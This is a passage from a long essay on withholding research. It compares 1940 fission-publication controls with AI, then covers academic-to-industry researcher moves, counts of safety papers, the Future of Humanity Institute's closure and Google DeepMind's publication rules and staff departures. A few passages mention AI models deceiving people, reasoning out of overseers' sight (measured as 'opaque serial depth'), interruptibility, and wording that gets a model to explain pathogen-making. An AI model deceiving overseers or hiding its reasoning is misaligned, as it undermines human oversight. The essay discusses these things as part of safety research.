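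Two results from that spring mattered greatly for a bomb. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite, a form of carbon, suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Pegram had changed his mind since 1939 and also asked Fermi to keep it secret. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element capable of fission. That element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a weapon, and he agreed to delay publication.

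Then, on 15 June, the Physical Review printed a report by two Berkeley physicists on the first step of the same process. They had missed the connection with fission research. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, found a way to prevent such accidents. Having recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed that its research council control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, Weart to around the beginning of June. The council set up a committee for all fields of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. Journal editors sent him papers that might need to be withheld. He circulated them to the members, then told the editors which to withhold. A limited number of researchers could read the withheld papers, which Breit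 expected to publish eventually with their original dates.

In a telephone interview with Weart (1975), *Gregory Breit*, Breit said he had named the subcommittee after isotopes, the different forms of an element, to avoid mentioning uranium. He said he had also left Szilard out because of some prejudice against him.

The scheme was voluntary and the government took no part, but within a few weeks it covered all American fission research. Breit did not have to persuade every laboratory, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. Journal editors could check submissions and stop a paper before publication. Szilard's 1939 plan could not do this without Joliot's cooperation.

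The scheme also protected scientists' credit for being first to a discovery. In April 1946 the Physical Review published many of the 18 withheld articles and letters on a list that Tate had drawn up (APS News, *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, 2024). The published papers included two reports on the discovery of plutonium that the journal had received in early 1941. Two of the discoverers, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

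War made physicists more willing to cooperate. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that now "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Breit was also asking for less than Szilard had in 1939. His plan only required American physicists to keep results from foreigners, whereas Szilard's had required competitors in four countries to trust one another.

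### From the journals to the state

Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany but have Britain or the United States pursue them. He and Albert Einstein appealed to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt appointed the uranium committee that autumn. In June 1940 the committee became part of the new National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and Breit became a member. Columbia received the first contract, for $40,000, that November. A year later the programme had 16 projects worth about $300,000 in total.

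British scientists then persuaded Bush that a bomb was feasible, and in 1942 the Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Ord puts the cost of the whole American programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion. At its peak it employed more than 125,000 people.

Secrecy grew along with the programme. Wellerstein told Grace that individuals managed it at first, followed by the journals, civilian officials and finally, by 1943, the Army. He thinks the failed campaign of 1939 mattered because it got physicists thinking about security and led to lasting institutions of secrecy. The founders of these institutions expected them to be temporary. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, reports that former project scientists argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". Much of the secrecy nevertheless became permanent.

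Withholding fission research worked once it served national advantage. In 1939 Szilard asked physicists in several countries to risk losing credit because of a danger that many of them doubted, and the plan failed. American physicists cooperated almost completely when Breit asked them in 1940 to help protect their own side. Their silence did not stop anyone from building an atomic bomb, but by then they were withholding research to keep Germany from building one first.

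### Effects on the German and Soviet programmes

Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Ord provides evidence that weakens this argument. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the Physical Review in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. The Germans also worked out the idea of plutonium independently by July 1940, about two months after Turner, so withholding his paper probably gained little. British scientists made the same mistake about graphite until the Americans corrected them, which suggests that the secrecy also delayed an ally.

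In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, looked through foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia. Flerov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. A blog post by Ptak quotes another Soviet physicist, Igor Golovin, recalling that the complete lack of American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed.

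TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had publicly announced the American censorship, and that the Physical Review had gone from two issues a month to one. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving this clue.

Flerov's inference was probably less important than spying. Soviet agents had obtained a summary of the British bomb research by September 1941, and historians often estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb, first tested in 1949, by one to two years. But omissions from published work helped the Soviets again after the war. The second release of Smyth's account left out a sentence from the first about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

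### Limits of the comparison with AI

Scientists kept to the 1940 scheme because of war and national loyalty. Ord pointed out in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that technologies such as AI are not themselves weapons. But armed forces now buy AI, and governments that describe AI development as a race may be able to draw on some of the same loyalty. That loyalty would make it easier to withhold research from rival countries, but it would not help rivals agree on safety.

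Private ownership makes it harder to tell why research is withheld. A physicist who withheld a paper in 1939 risked losing credit, so withholding it was some evidence of sincere concern. An AI company can gain commercially by hiding its methods, so its silence is only weak evidence that it is worried. Companies can also publish on their own websites and release products directly, so no editor can hold back their work as Tate did with fission papers.

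Far more people would also have to cooperate in AI. Two groups were measuring fission neutrons in early 1939, whereas Baviskar and colleagues' study of AI hiring covered about 2,000 leading scientists.

Software can also be copied. A government that had every fission paper still needed uranium and vast factories, and about two-thirds of American spending on the bomb went on construction. A trained AI model is a set of files, so anyone who steals it can run it on suitable computers without repeating the training. AI research methods are more like the fission papers, because a rival that learns how to train a frontier model still needs the computing power to do it.

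Ord nevertheless thinks AI developers should take a warning from the success of Soviet spying. If key ideas leak within two months to two years even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, a leading team cannot count on having time for safety research after it has built a powerful system. It would have to do that research while building the system.

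## Researchers moving from universities to companies

If safety research has to happen while companies build powerful systems, as Ord suggests, companies need people who can do it, and they recruit many of them from universities. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. Technology companies were beginning to compete for people with that skill, and in 2013 Google bought a start-up from Hinton's laboratory and hired all three. Two large studies from 2026 measure how common such moves became and what happened to the movers' published work.

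### Pay and departures

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links a database of academic papers to US Census Bureau records of jobs and pay. It follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing when they left academia. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals as well as technology companies.

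Pay rose fastest for the highest earners. In 2015 dollars, earnings for the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while in universities they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap is probably wider, because the industry figures leave out share options not yet cashed in. Average pay for AI academics fell by 22 per cent after inflation, partly because the data included a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers.

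The share of AI academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s, and about 70 per cent of those who left stayed in industry for the next five years. Young, successful researchers were the most likely to leave. Schneier and Sanders cite a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

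Large, established firms gained most. The yearly rate at which researchers under 40 moved to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rate for all other firms did not change. Some of the increase may come from Google, which turned 20 in 2018 and then began to count as an established firm.

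Some academics work for companies without leaving their universities. The share of AI academics with a second job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, and the records miss most consulting. These academics can carry knowledge between universities and companies, but they must keep the company's secrets.

Akcigit and colleagues could match only 63 per cent of paper-and-author pairs to a Census record. Their data cover only the United States and end the year before ChatGPT came out, so they miss the most intense period of recruitment.

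### A test of cause

Researchers who publish a lot in AI might move to companies because companies seek them out, or because they always wanted such jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu try to distinguish these explanations in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They matched authors at 89 computer science conferences with online career profiles and obtained job histories for about 150,000 people worldwide. Three years after finishing a doctorate, 26 per cent of the 2005 graduates were on the tenure track, the usual route to a permanent professorship, compared with 15 per cent of the 2020 graduates. Over the same period, the share working at one of six "top firms" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 per cent.

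The causal test uses data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that has made its submissions, referees' reports and decisions public since 2017. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10, and an editor decides whether to accept it. The conference rejects most papers with an average score below 5 and accepts more than 80 per cent of those above 6.5. Between those scores, the decision depends a lot on which editor handles the paper, so two authors with similar papers can get different results partly by luck.

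Miserocchi and colleagues looked at some 18,000 authors who submitted to the conference for the first time between 2017 and 2020. To measure moves into top firms, they left out anyone who already worked at one the year before. A plain comparison of accepted and rejected authors would still mislead, because the accepted ones had better papers and stronger careers to begin with. So the study estimates each author's probability of acceptance, *p*, from the referees' scores and the author's age, education, publications and previous jobs. Each accepted author counts once, and each rejected author counts

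*p*/(1 − *p*) times

A rejected author who had an 80 per cent chance of acceptance has a weight of 4, and one who had a 20 per cent chance has a weight of 0.25. The study sets these weights so that the two groups have the same average on every characteristic used to estimate *p*.

It then compares how the groups' employment changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among accepted authors − change among reweighted rejected authors

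As an invented example, suppose that nobody in either group worked at a top firm before the conference, and that three years after it 10 per cent of accepted authors did, compared with 6 per cent of the reweighted rejected authors. The estimated effect of acceptance would be 4 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved to top firms at the same rate without the conference's decision.

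In the real data, acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points in the third year, while for established academics it stayed at about 2. Companies are therefore drawing people away mostly before they have trained students. Among students and postdocs, acceptance moved men towards top firms and women towards tenure-track posts.

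Even after reweighting, the rejected papers scored 0.38 points lower on average than the accepted ones, so employers may have been responding partly to better work and not only to publication. But the results hold up under several ways of making the comparison, and it seems fair to conclude that top firms use conference papers to find people.

### Fewer papers, more patents

The conference test shows that publishing makes a move more likely, but not how the move affects a researcher's output. To study that effect, both studies compare people who went to companies with people who took a new academic job, since both groups were willing to change employer.

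| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Any employer outside higher education | Six top firms |
| Comparison group | Academics who changed university | Researchers who took tenure-track posts |
| Time after the move | Three years | Five years |
| Fall in papers per year | About 64% | About 57% |

The two studies found similar falls despite gathering their data very differently, which is reassuring. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce published research by about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year. They urge caution about these totals. Researchers who hope for a company job may publish unusually fast beforehand, which would exaggerate the later fall. If their output was rising anyway and would have kept rising, the estimate is too low.

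By contrast, Akcigit and colleagues found that patents by researchers who moved to companies rose by 530 per cent. This was from a low base, since their chance of patenting anything rose by only 6 percentage points. Patents are public, so patenting an invention discloses it. However, companies patent things they might want to sell or defend, and they have no reason to patent the discovery that a model fails a safety test.

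The effect on research quality is less clear. Compared with researchers who took tenure-track posts, those who moved to top firms became more likely to write AI papers among the most-cited tenth, but less likely to write such highly cited papers in the rest of computer science. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that work tended to become less novel and less influential after a move to industry. The studies use different data and comparisons, and a highly cited paper is not necessarily original.

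Some of the steepest declines were in papers on security and robotics, and papers on software engineering fell too. Miserocchi and colleagues note that academics in these fields help check whether surgical robots behave safely, or find faults in code that other people rely on. When these academics move to companies, they may do the same checks for their new employer, but outsiders no longer see the results.

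### More safety papers all the same

Published safety research nevertheless grew rapidly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. It found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). The conferences almost tripled in size over those years, but that explains little of the growth, since at the 2020 share they would have had only about 99 safety papers in 2025.

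The narrow definition covered work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. It left out general reliability, as well as most work on bias and privacy, which Silva counted as ethics. A second language model agreed with the first on 98 per cent of decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading, and on 85 per cent of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper.

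The number of safety papers could grow even as researchers left universities. The periods only partly overlap, as the Census data end in 2021 and safety papers rose sharply later, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. New students also replace those who leave, and chatbots gave them a great deal to study. The count does not separate papers by employer, so company staff may have written many of them.

A rough calculation suggests that departures have not reduced the number of safety papers by much. If 6.4 per cent of the 1,050 missing AI papers had been about safety, that would be about 67 a year, which is small compared with 1,282. The calculation mixes different years and conferences. It also counts all papers equally, although one careful attempt to repeat a company's safety test might matter more than dozens of variations on a familiar method.

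The growth was also uneven. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, deception by models, or control (keeping a model in check even if it is untrustworthy). Companies stress these risks most in their safety policies. They often publish such work on their own websites, where a count of conference papers would miss it, and some of it may be too sensitive to publish at all.

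### Which harms get studied

Company researchers seem to prefer questions they can answer before a product is released. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. The study also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

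Part of this has an innocent explanation. Fixing a model costs a developer least before release, and for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, waiting to see what happens in use would be reckless. But other harms appear only when millions of people use a product in ways nobody tested. The company holds the records that would reveal these harms, and it may not want to publish evidence that its product causes harm. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to those records.

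Commercial motives can't fully explain the preference for technical tests, because academics share it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 per cent of them in universities, and interviewed 17. The researchers broadly agreed that studies of people produce useful evidence, but technical researchers valued such studies less than others did, and many of those taking part lacked the time, money or access to participants to run them. Silva's count is consistent with these findings. Only 0.8 per cent of safety papers drew on systems in use and about 1 per cent studied people, compared with 4.8 per cent and about 10 per cent of ethics papers. Silva's main complaint is that safety research overlooks some groups as a result. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

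Another worry is that company funding creates a closed circle of researchers who mainly read and cite each other. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, tested this with about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements, so they missed undeclared support. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 per cent more often than the average across all funding types.

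Gnewuch and Ruas call this level of insularity moderate. Papers with public or charitable funding were more insular than industry-funded papers, and so were papers with no funding. The evidence that company research is isolated from other research is therefore weak.

Other researchers cite industry-funded papers heavily. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Some of those citations go to tools that the whole field uses, such as PyTorch, a programming library from Meta. Even so, if academics take many of their methods and questions from company papers, a company's preference for testing before release could spread to universities without researchers moving between them. Gnewuch and Ruas did not look at safety papers separately, so this is a guess.

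### What universities can still do

Universities train most of the people companies want to hire, so companies have a reason to keep universities strong. But hiring a professor, unlike hiring a student, may reduce the supply of future students, which harms the company and all its rivals. No single company gains much by holding back from hiring professors, so the incentives resemble those in the two-company safety game.

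Academics can also criticise a product without its maker's permission. Akcigit and colleagues say that universities still contribute peer review, replication and independent evaluation. These outside checks give rivals a better reason to believe a company's test results. Akcigit and colleagues also think universities are well placed for long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety.

However, researchers need access to a model to replicate a study of it. Chesterman and Loy describe researchers at poorer universities who depend on free versions of commercial systems, which the companies can restrict or withdraw at any time. Researchers cannot repeat a study if the model has since changed or disappeared. Almost no university can afford to train a comparable model from scratch. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, according to Schneier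 and Sanders.

Universities can reduce their dependence on companies by building smaller, open models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre have released Apertus, a language model whose code, weights, training data and development process are public, so anyone can trace how its training shaped its behaviour. But Apertus was not built to match frontier models, and it won't show dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. To study those dangers, researchers still need a company's cooperation or a job at one.

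Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging research, recording where data and results came from, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. That seems sensible, but it is hard for universities to judge work on systems they have never been able to examine. A university that lost all its frontier researchers would also lose much of the tacit knowledge needed to spot a flawed test.

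### The Future of Humanity Institute

A university can also lose safety researchers by closing the place where they work. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied threats to human survival, including AI, from 2005 to 2024. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it largely with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, and it brought together researchers from many disciplines. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits it with the concept of existential risk, a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

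Bostrom's colleagues included Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, and Anders Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience. The three helped produce the race model and the theory of the unilateralist's curse. The institute also worked with people inside companies. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist at DeepMind, published a method for interrupting a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. According to a summary of Sandberg's final report, the institute produced hundreds of papers, held dozens of conferences and workshops, and influenced policy.

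The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 because of a conflict with its own university. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. In its closing statement, it said that the faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is the institute's own account, and Sandberg (2024) warns that his longer history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete.

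Some of its people and ideas had already moved elsewhere. Miles Brundage left for OpenAI in 2018 and a year later co-wrote the paper with Askell and Hadfield on cooperation between AI companies. Allan Dafoe, who had founded the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, went to DeepMind. The centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. These are prominent cases, and other researchers may have left the field altogether.

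On a pessimistic reading, the closure removed a neutral meeting place. A philosopher, a company scientist and a civil servant could discuss a possible danger at Oxford without any of them being on a rival's premises. The institute could also study questions that would not lead to a product, and had begun doing so years before AI companies had large safety teams.

A more hopeful reading is that the institute's ideas reached the people who decide what to build. Researchers at Oxford can recommend that developers slow down or share safety results, but they cannot require it. Someone at OpenAI or DeepMind who holds the same view can at least argue for it before a release, and knows things about the model that no outsider does. Such work can also continue outside a university, as it has at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

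The hopeful reading fits the early departures better than it fits the institute's closure. When Brundage and Dafoe left, the institute still existed, so for a time there were people with similar concerns both inside the companies and at Oxford. Once the hiring freeze began, the institute could no longer replace those who left. The exchange of people became a one-way loss because of university administration rather than recruitment by companies.

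It is debatable how neutral the meeting ground was, because an institute that is independent of every AI company can still represent one school of thought. Bo and colleagues note that critics accuse the AI safety movement, which drew heavily on Bostrom's work, of ideological uniformity and of excluding people who don't share its assumptions.

Coordination probably depends most on whether safety researchers who join a company can still speak to people outside it. A researcher at Google DeepMind can warn its managers directly about a danger, but other developers will learn of it only if the company allows publication or someone there tells them.

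## Google DeepMind's publication rules and the departure of its researchers

AI companies used to publish most of their research. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, written mostly by Google researchers, introduced the transformer in enough detail for anyone to build one. OpenAI built transformer models that led to ChatGPT, which made OpenAI one of Google's most serious competitors. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, now restricts what its researchers can publish, and many of them have left for rivals.

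### The end of publication by default

OpenAI was one of the first companies to hold back a language model for safety reasons. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the full version, which was about twelve times larger, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent computer science graduates had already built and released a copy. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but a single outside team was enough to undercut it, as in the unilateralist's curse.

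OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its ordinary publishing but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to make such decisions common practice. Its white paper made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In its guidance, the Partnership treats openness as a matter of degree. A laboratory can wait until safeguards exist, release a system in stages, announce a release date in advance, or share the work only with people it trusts.

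The Partnership also described what can go wrong if organisations make these choices separately. A company may delay a system to work on safeguards, and a competitor may use the time to launch a similar system without any. A talented young researcher may avoid an employer that reviews papers for risk, because publishing everything is better for a career. A company may also cite responsible publication as its reason for withholding research when it really wants to protect its intellectual property.

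That last possibility became hard to rule out in March 2023, when OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. The report described the model's test results and safety work at length, but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Readers could not have worked out from the report which reason mattered more, because both lead to the same omissions.

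According to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, told staff in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

### DeepMind's review process

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to a description quoted by Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, the early idea was that staff would do pure research and leave profit aside. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put the combined laboratory to work on Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT.

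In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former research scientists, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine Google releasing the transformer papers today.

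ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes further complaints from the same story. DeepMind had blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' models because it did not want to seem "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies. Some researchers had left because of the rules, and one called a ban on publishing a "career killer".

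DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said that it still shared a lot of research and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws, and publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. That contradicts the researchers' account, unless managers distinguish between flaws that a rival can fix and general weaknesses in its model.

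Seven researchers described the publication process, and Google DeepMind did not deny tightening it. This supports their account, although they were anonymous and any whose papers were rejected may bear a grudge. The rules are internal, so outsiders cannot check what counts as "strategic".

### What departing researchers may do and say

An embargo on a paper achieves little if its authors can take the idea to a competitor the next day. DeepMind also uses non-compete clauses, which stop some departing employees from joining rivals for several months. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), some senior researchers must wait a year, on paid leave. Google said it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards.

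Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, wrote that employees contacted him every week "in despair" to ask how to escape these terms. He was leading AI work at Microsoft by then, and some of them were asking him for jobs, so he stood to gain from weaker terms. Reasonable non-competes are legal in Britain, but California does not enforce them, and some of DeepMind's British staff considered moving there.

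In the race model, a non-compete can make a leading company safer by keeping its know-how from the runner-up for longer. But it also makes it harder for researchers to resign over safety. And if a researcher has to spend a year at home before joining a new employer, their knowledge of whether the previous one is still running its safety tests will be a year out of date.

DeepMind's contracts have also restricted criticism. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported, based on a contract and interviews with two employees, that some British staff had agreed never to disparage Google in public, even after leaving. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One employee told the Post that even if a court would not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically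 intimidate people".

According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), an executive responded by telling employees that Google does not apply the restriction to people who have left, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extend it beyond employment. Employees want Google to change the old contracts too. British law protects some public-interest disclosures, including those by former employees, but a worried engineer may not know in advance whether a statement qualifies.

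None of this bans discussion of human extinction. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the probability of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about the risk. In September 2026 a former DeepMind employee warned much more bluntly that AI could "kill all humans", according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

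However, an executive can discuss the danger of AI in general without criticising Google, while an engineer who says that Google tested a particular model too little is criticising the company. Other companies would need that kind of information to know whether Google was keeping a promise. Current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind made a similar point in a 2024 open letter, claiming that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limitations and the adequacy of their protective measures (quoted in Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

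### How many left, and where they went

The best public figures on departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. It used public information compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind had about 12 arrivals for every departure in the second quarter of 2023 but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the 12 months before the analysis, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

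DeepMind was still gaining staff when its ratio of hires to departures fell from 12 to 2. The ratio can also fall because hiring slows, even if departures don't rise. If a laboratory hires 120 people and loses 10, its ratio is 12. If it later hires 20 and still loses 10, the ratio is 2.

Fast-growing companies have high ratios for the same reason. If a company's staff grows by a share *g* in a year and a share *q* of the original staff leaves, it must hire *g* + *q*, so

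arrivals per departure = (*g* + *q*)/*q* = 1 + *g*/*q*

Suppose that 10 per cent of staff left every company each year. The growth rates that Zeki found would then produce very different ratios:

| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Ratio if 10% left each year | Ratio that Zeki found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
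| OpenAI | 97% | 10.7 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16.2 | 22 (2025) |

Much of the gap between DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore come from growth rather than loyalty, although the last column suggests that Anthropic is also better at keeping people. The comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios cover shorter periods.

The first and last figures in DeepMind's decline may also be slightly misleading. Google announced the merger with Google Brain in April 2023, so if Zeki counted any of Brain's staff as arrivals, the starting ratio is too high. Zeki compiled its data before the last quarter ended, and that quarter followed an unusual run of departures in June.

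Zeki also reports a net loss of expertise in language models and related systems, because 19.2 per cent of leavers specialised in them but only 15.6 per cent of joiners did. With two joiners for every leaver, though, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. It has probably lost experience rather than numbers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, as did two of his AlphaFold colleagues. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI.

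Others founded companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence with $1.1 billion from investors. Dean and three colleagues left in August to start Discovery Loop. Zeki's published figures don't separate safety researchers from the rest, so they cannot show whether safety practices moved with the people who left.

### Why they left

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's decline coincided with its tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. But DeepMind tightened the rules around the same time as it faced fiercer competition, merged with Google Brain and pushed to improve Gemini, so the timing alone doesn't show which of these led people to leave.

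Three current and two former employees gave Nolan several other reasons:

- large cash offers from rivals such as Meta and Microsoft
- shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public
- frustration with Google's position in the AI race
- sinking morale

A former engineer added that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google.

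A few researchers left over military work. One research scientist wrote in the newsletter Transformer that he resigned after Google signed a Pentagon deal he had spent months trying to stop. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 because of Google's growing involvement in military AI, and told the BBC that she would ignore the ban on criticism.

Where the researchers went suggests that publication was not the main reason most of them left. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their most valuable training methods secret, so a researcher who mainly wanted to publish freely would have done better at a university. Still, some of the Financial Times's sources did leave because of the rules. A proper test, which only Google has the records to run, would compare researchers whose papers were embargoed with similar colleagues whose papers were cleared, as the conference study in the previous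 section compared accepted and rejected authors.

### What is worth withholding

Whether withholding research makes AI safer depends on what a company withholds and from whom. In 1940, physicists kept fission results from Germany but let selected colleagues read them. AI companies can also share research selectively, and the right choice differs for a capability method, a dangerous use, a weakness in a rival's model and a failed safety technique.

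If a laboratory publishes a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, every competitor can use it, more teams can reach the frontier, and the leader has less time to be careful. Withholding a capability method like this therefore probably helps safety, even when the motive is profit. The benefit may not last long, because other teams can find the same method and departing employees can take it with them.

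Keeping a new method secret is a problem for safety when the method makes models harder to oversee. People can learn something about a model's intentions from the reasoning it writes down, but some designs could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a measure of this, called "opaque serial depth", which DeepMind's safety researchers developed. A company could publish that measurement for a new model while keeping the training recipe secret.

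A dangerous use is different because attackers as well as competitors might copy it. If a researcher discovers wording that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, publishing the exact words would be reckless. But if the company tells nobody, other developers may release models with the same fault. Under coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, whoever discovers a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. This also works for AI when there is a maker who can fix the problem.

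Sometimes no developer can fix the flaw that research exposes. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a limitation of human eyesight rather than a software bug. A researcher could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that, and searching for the right people may itself spread the idea. In such cases it seems best to tell other developers and government institutes that the danger exists, restrict the working details, and set a date to reconsider.

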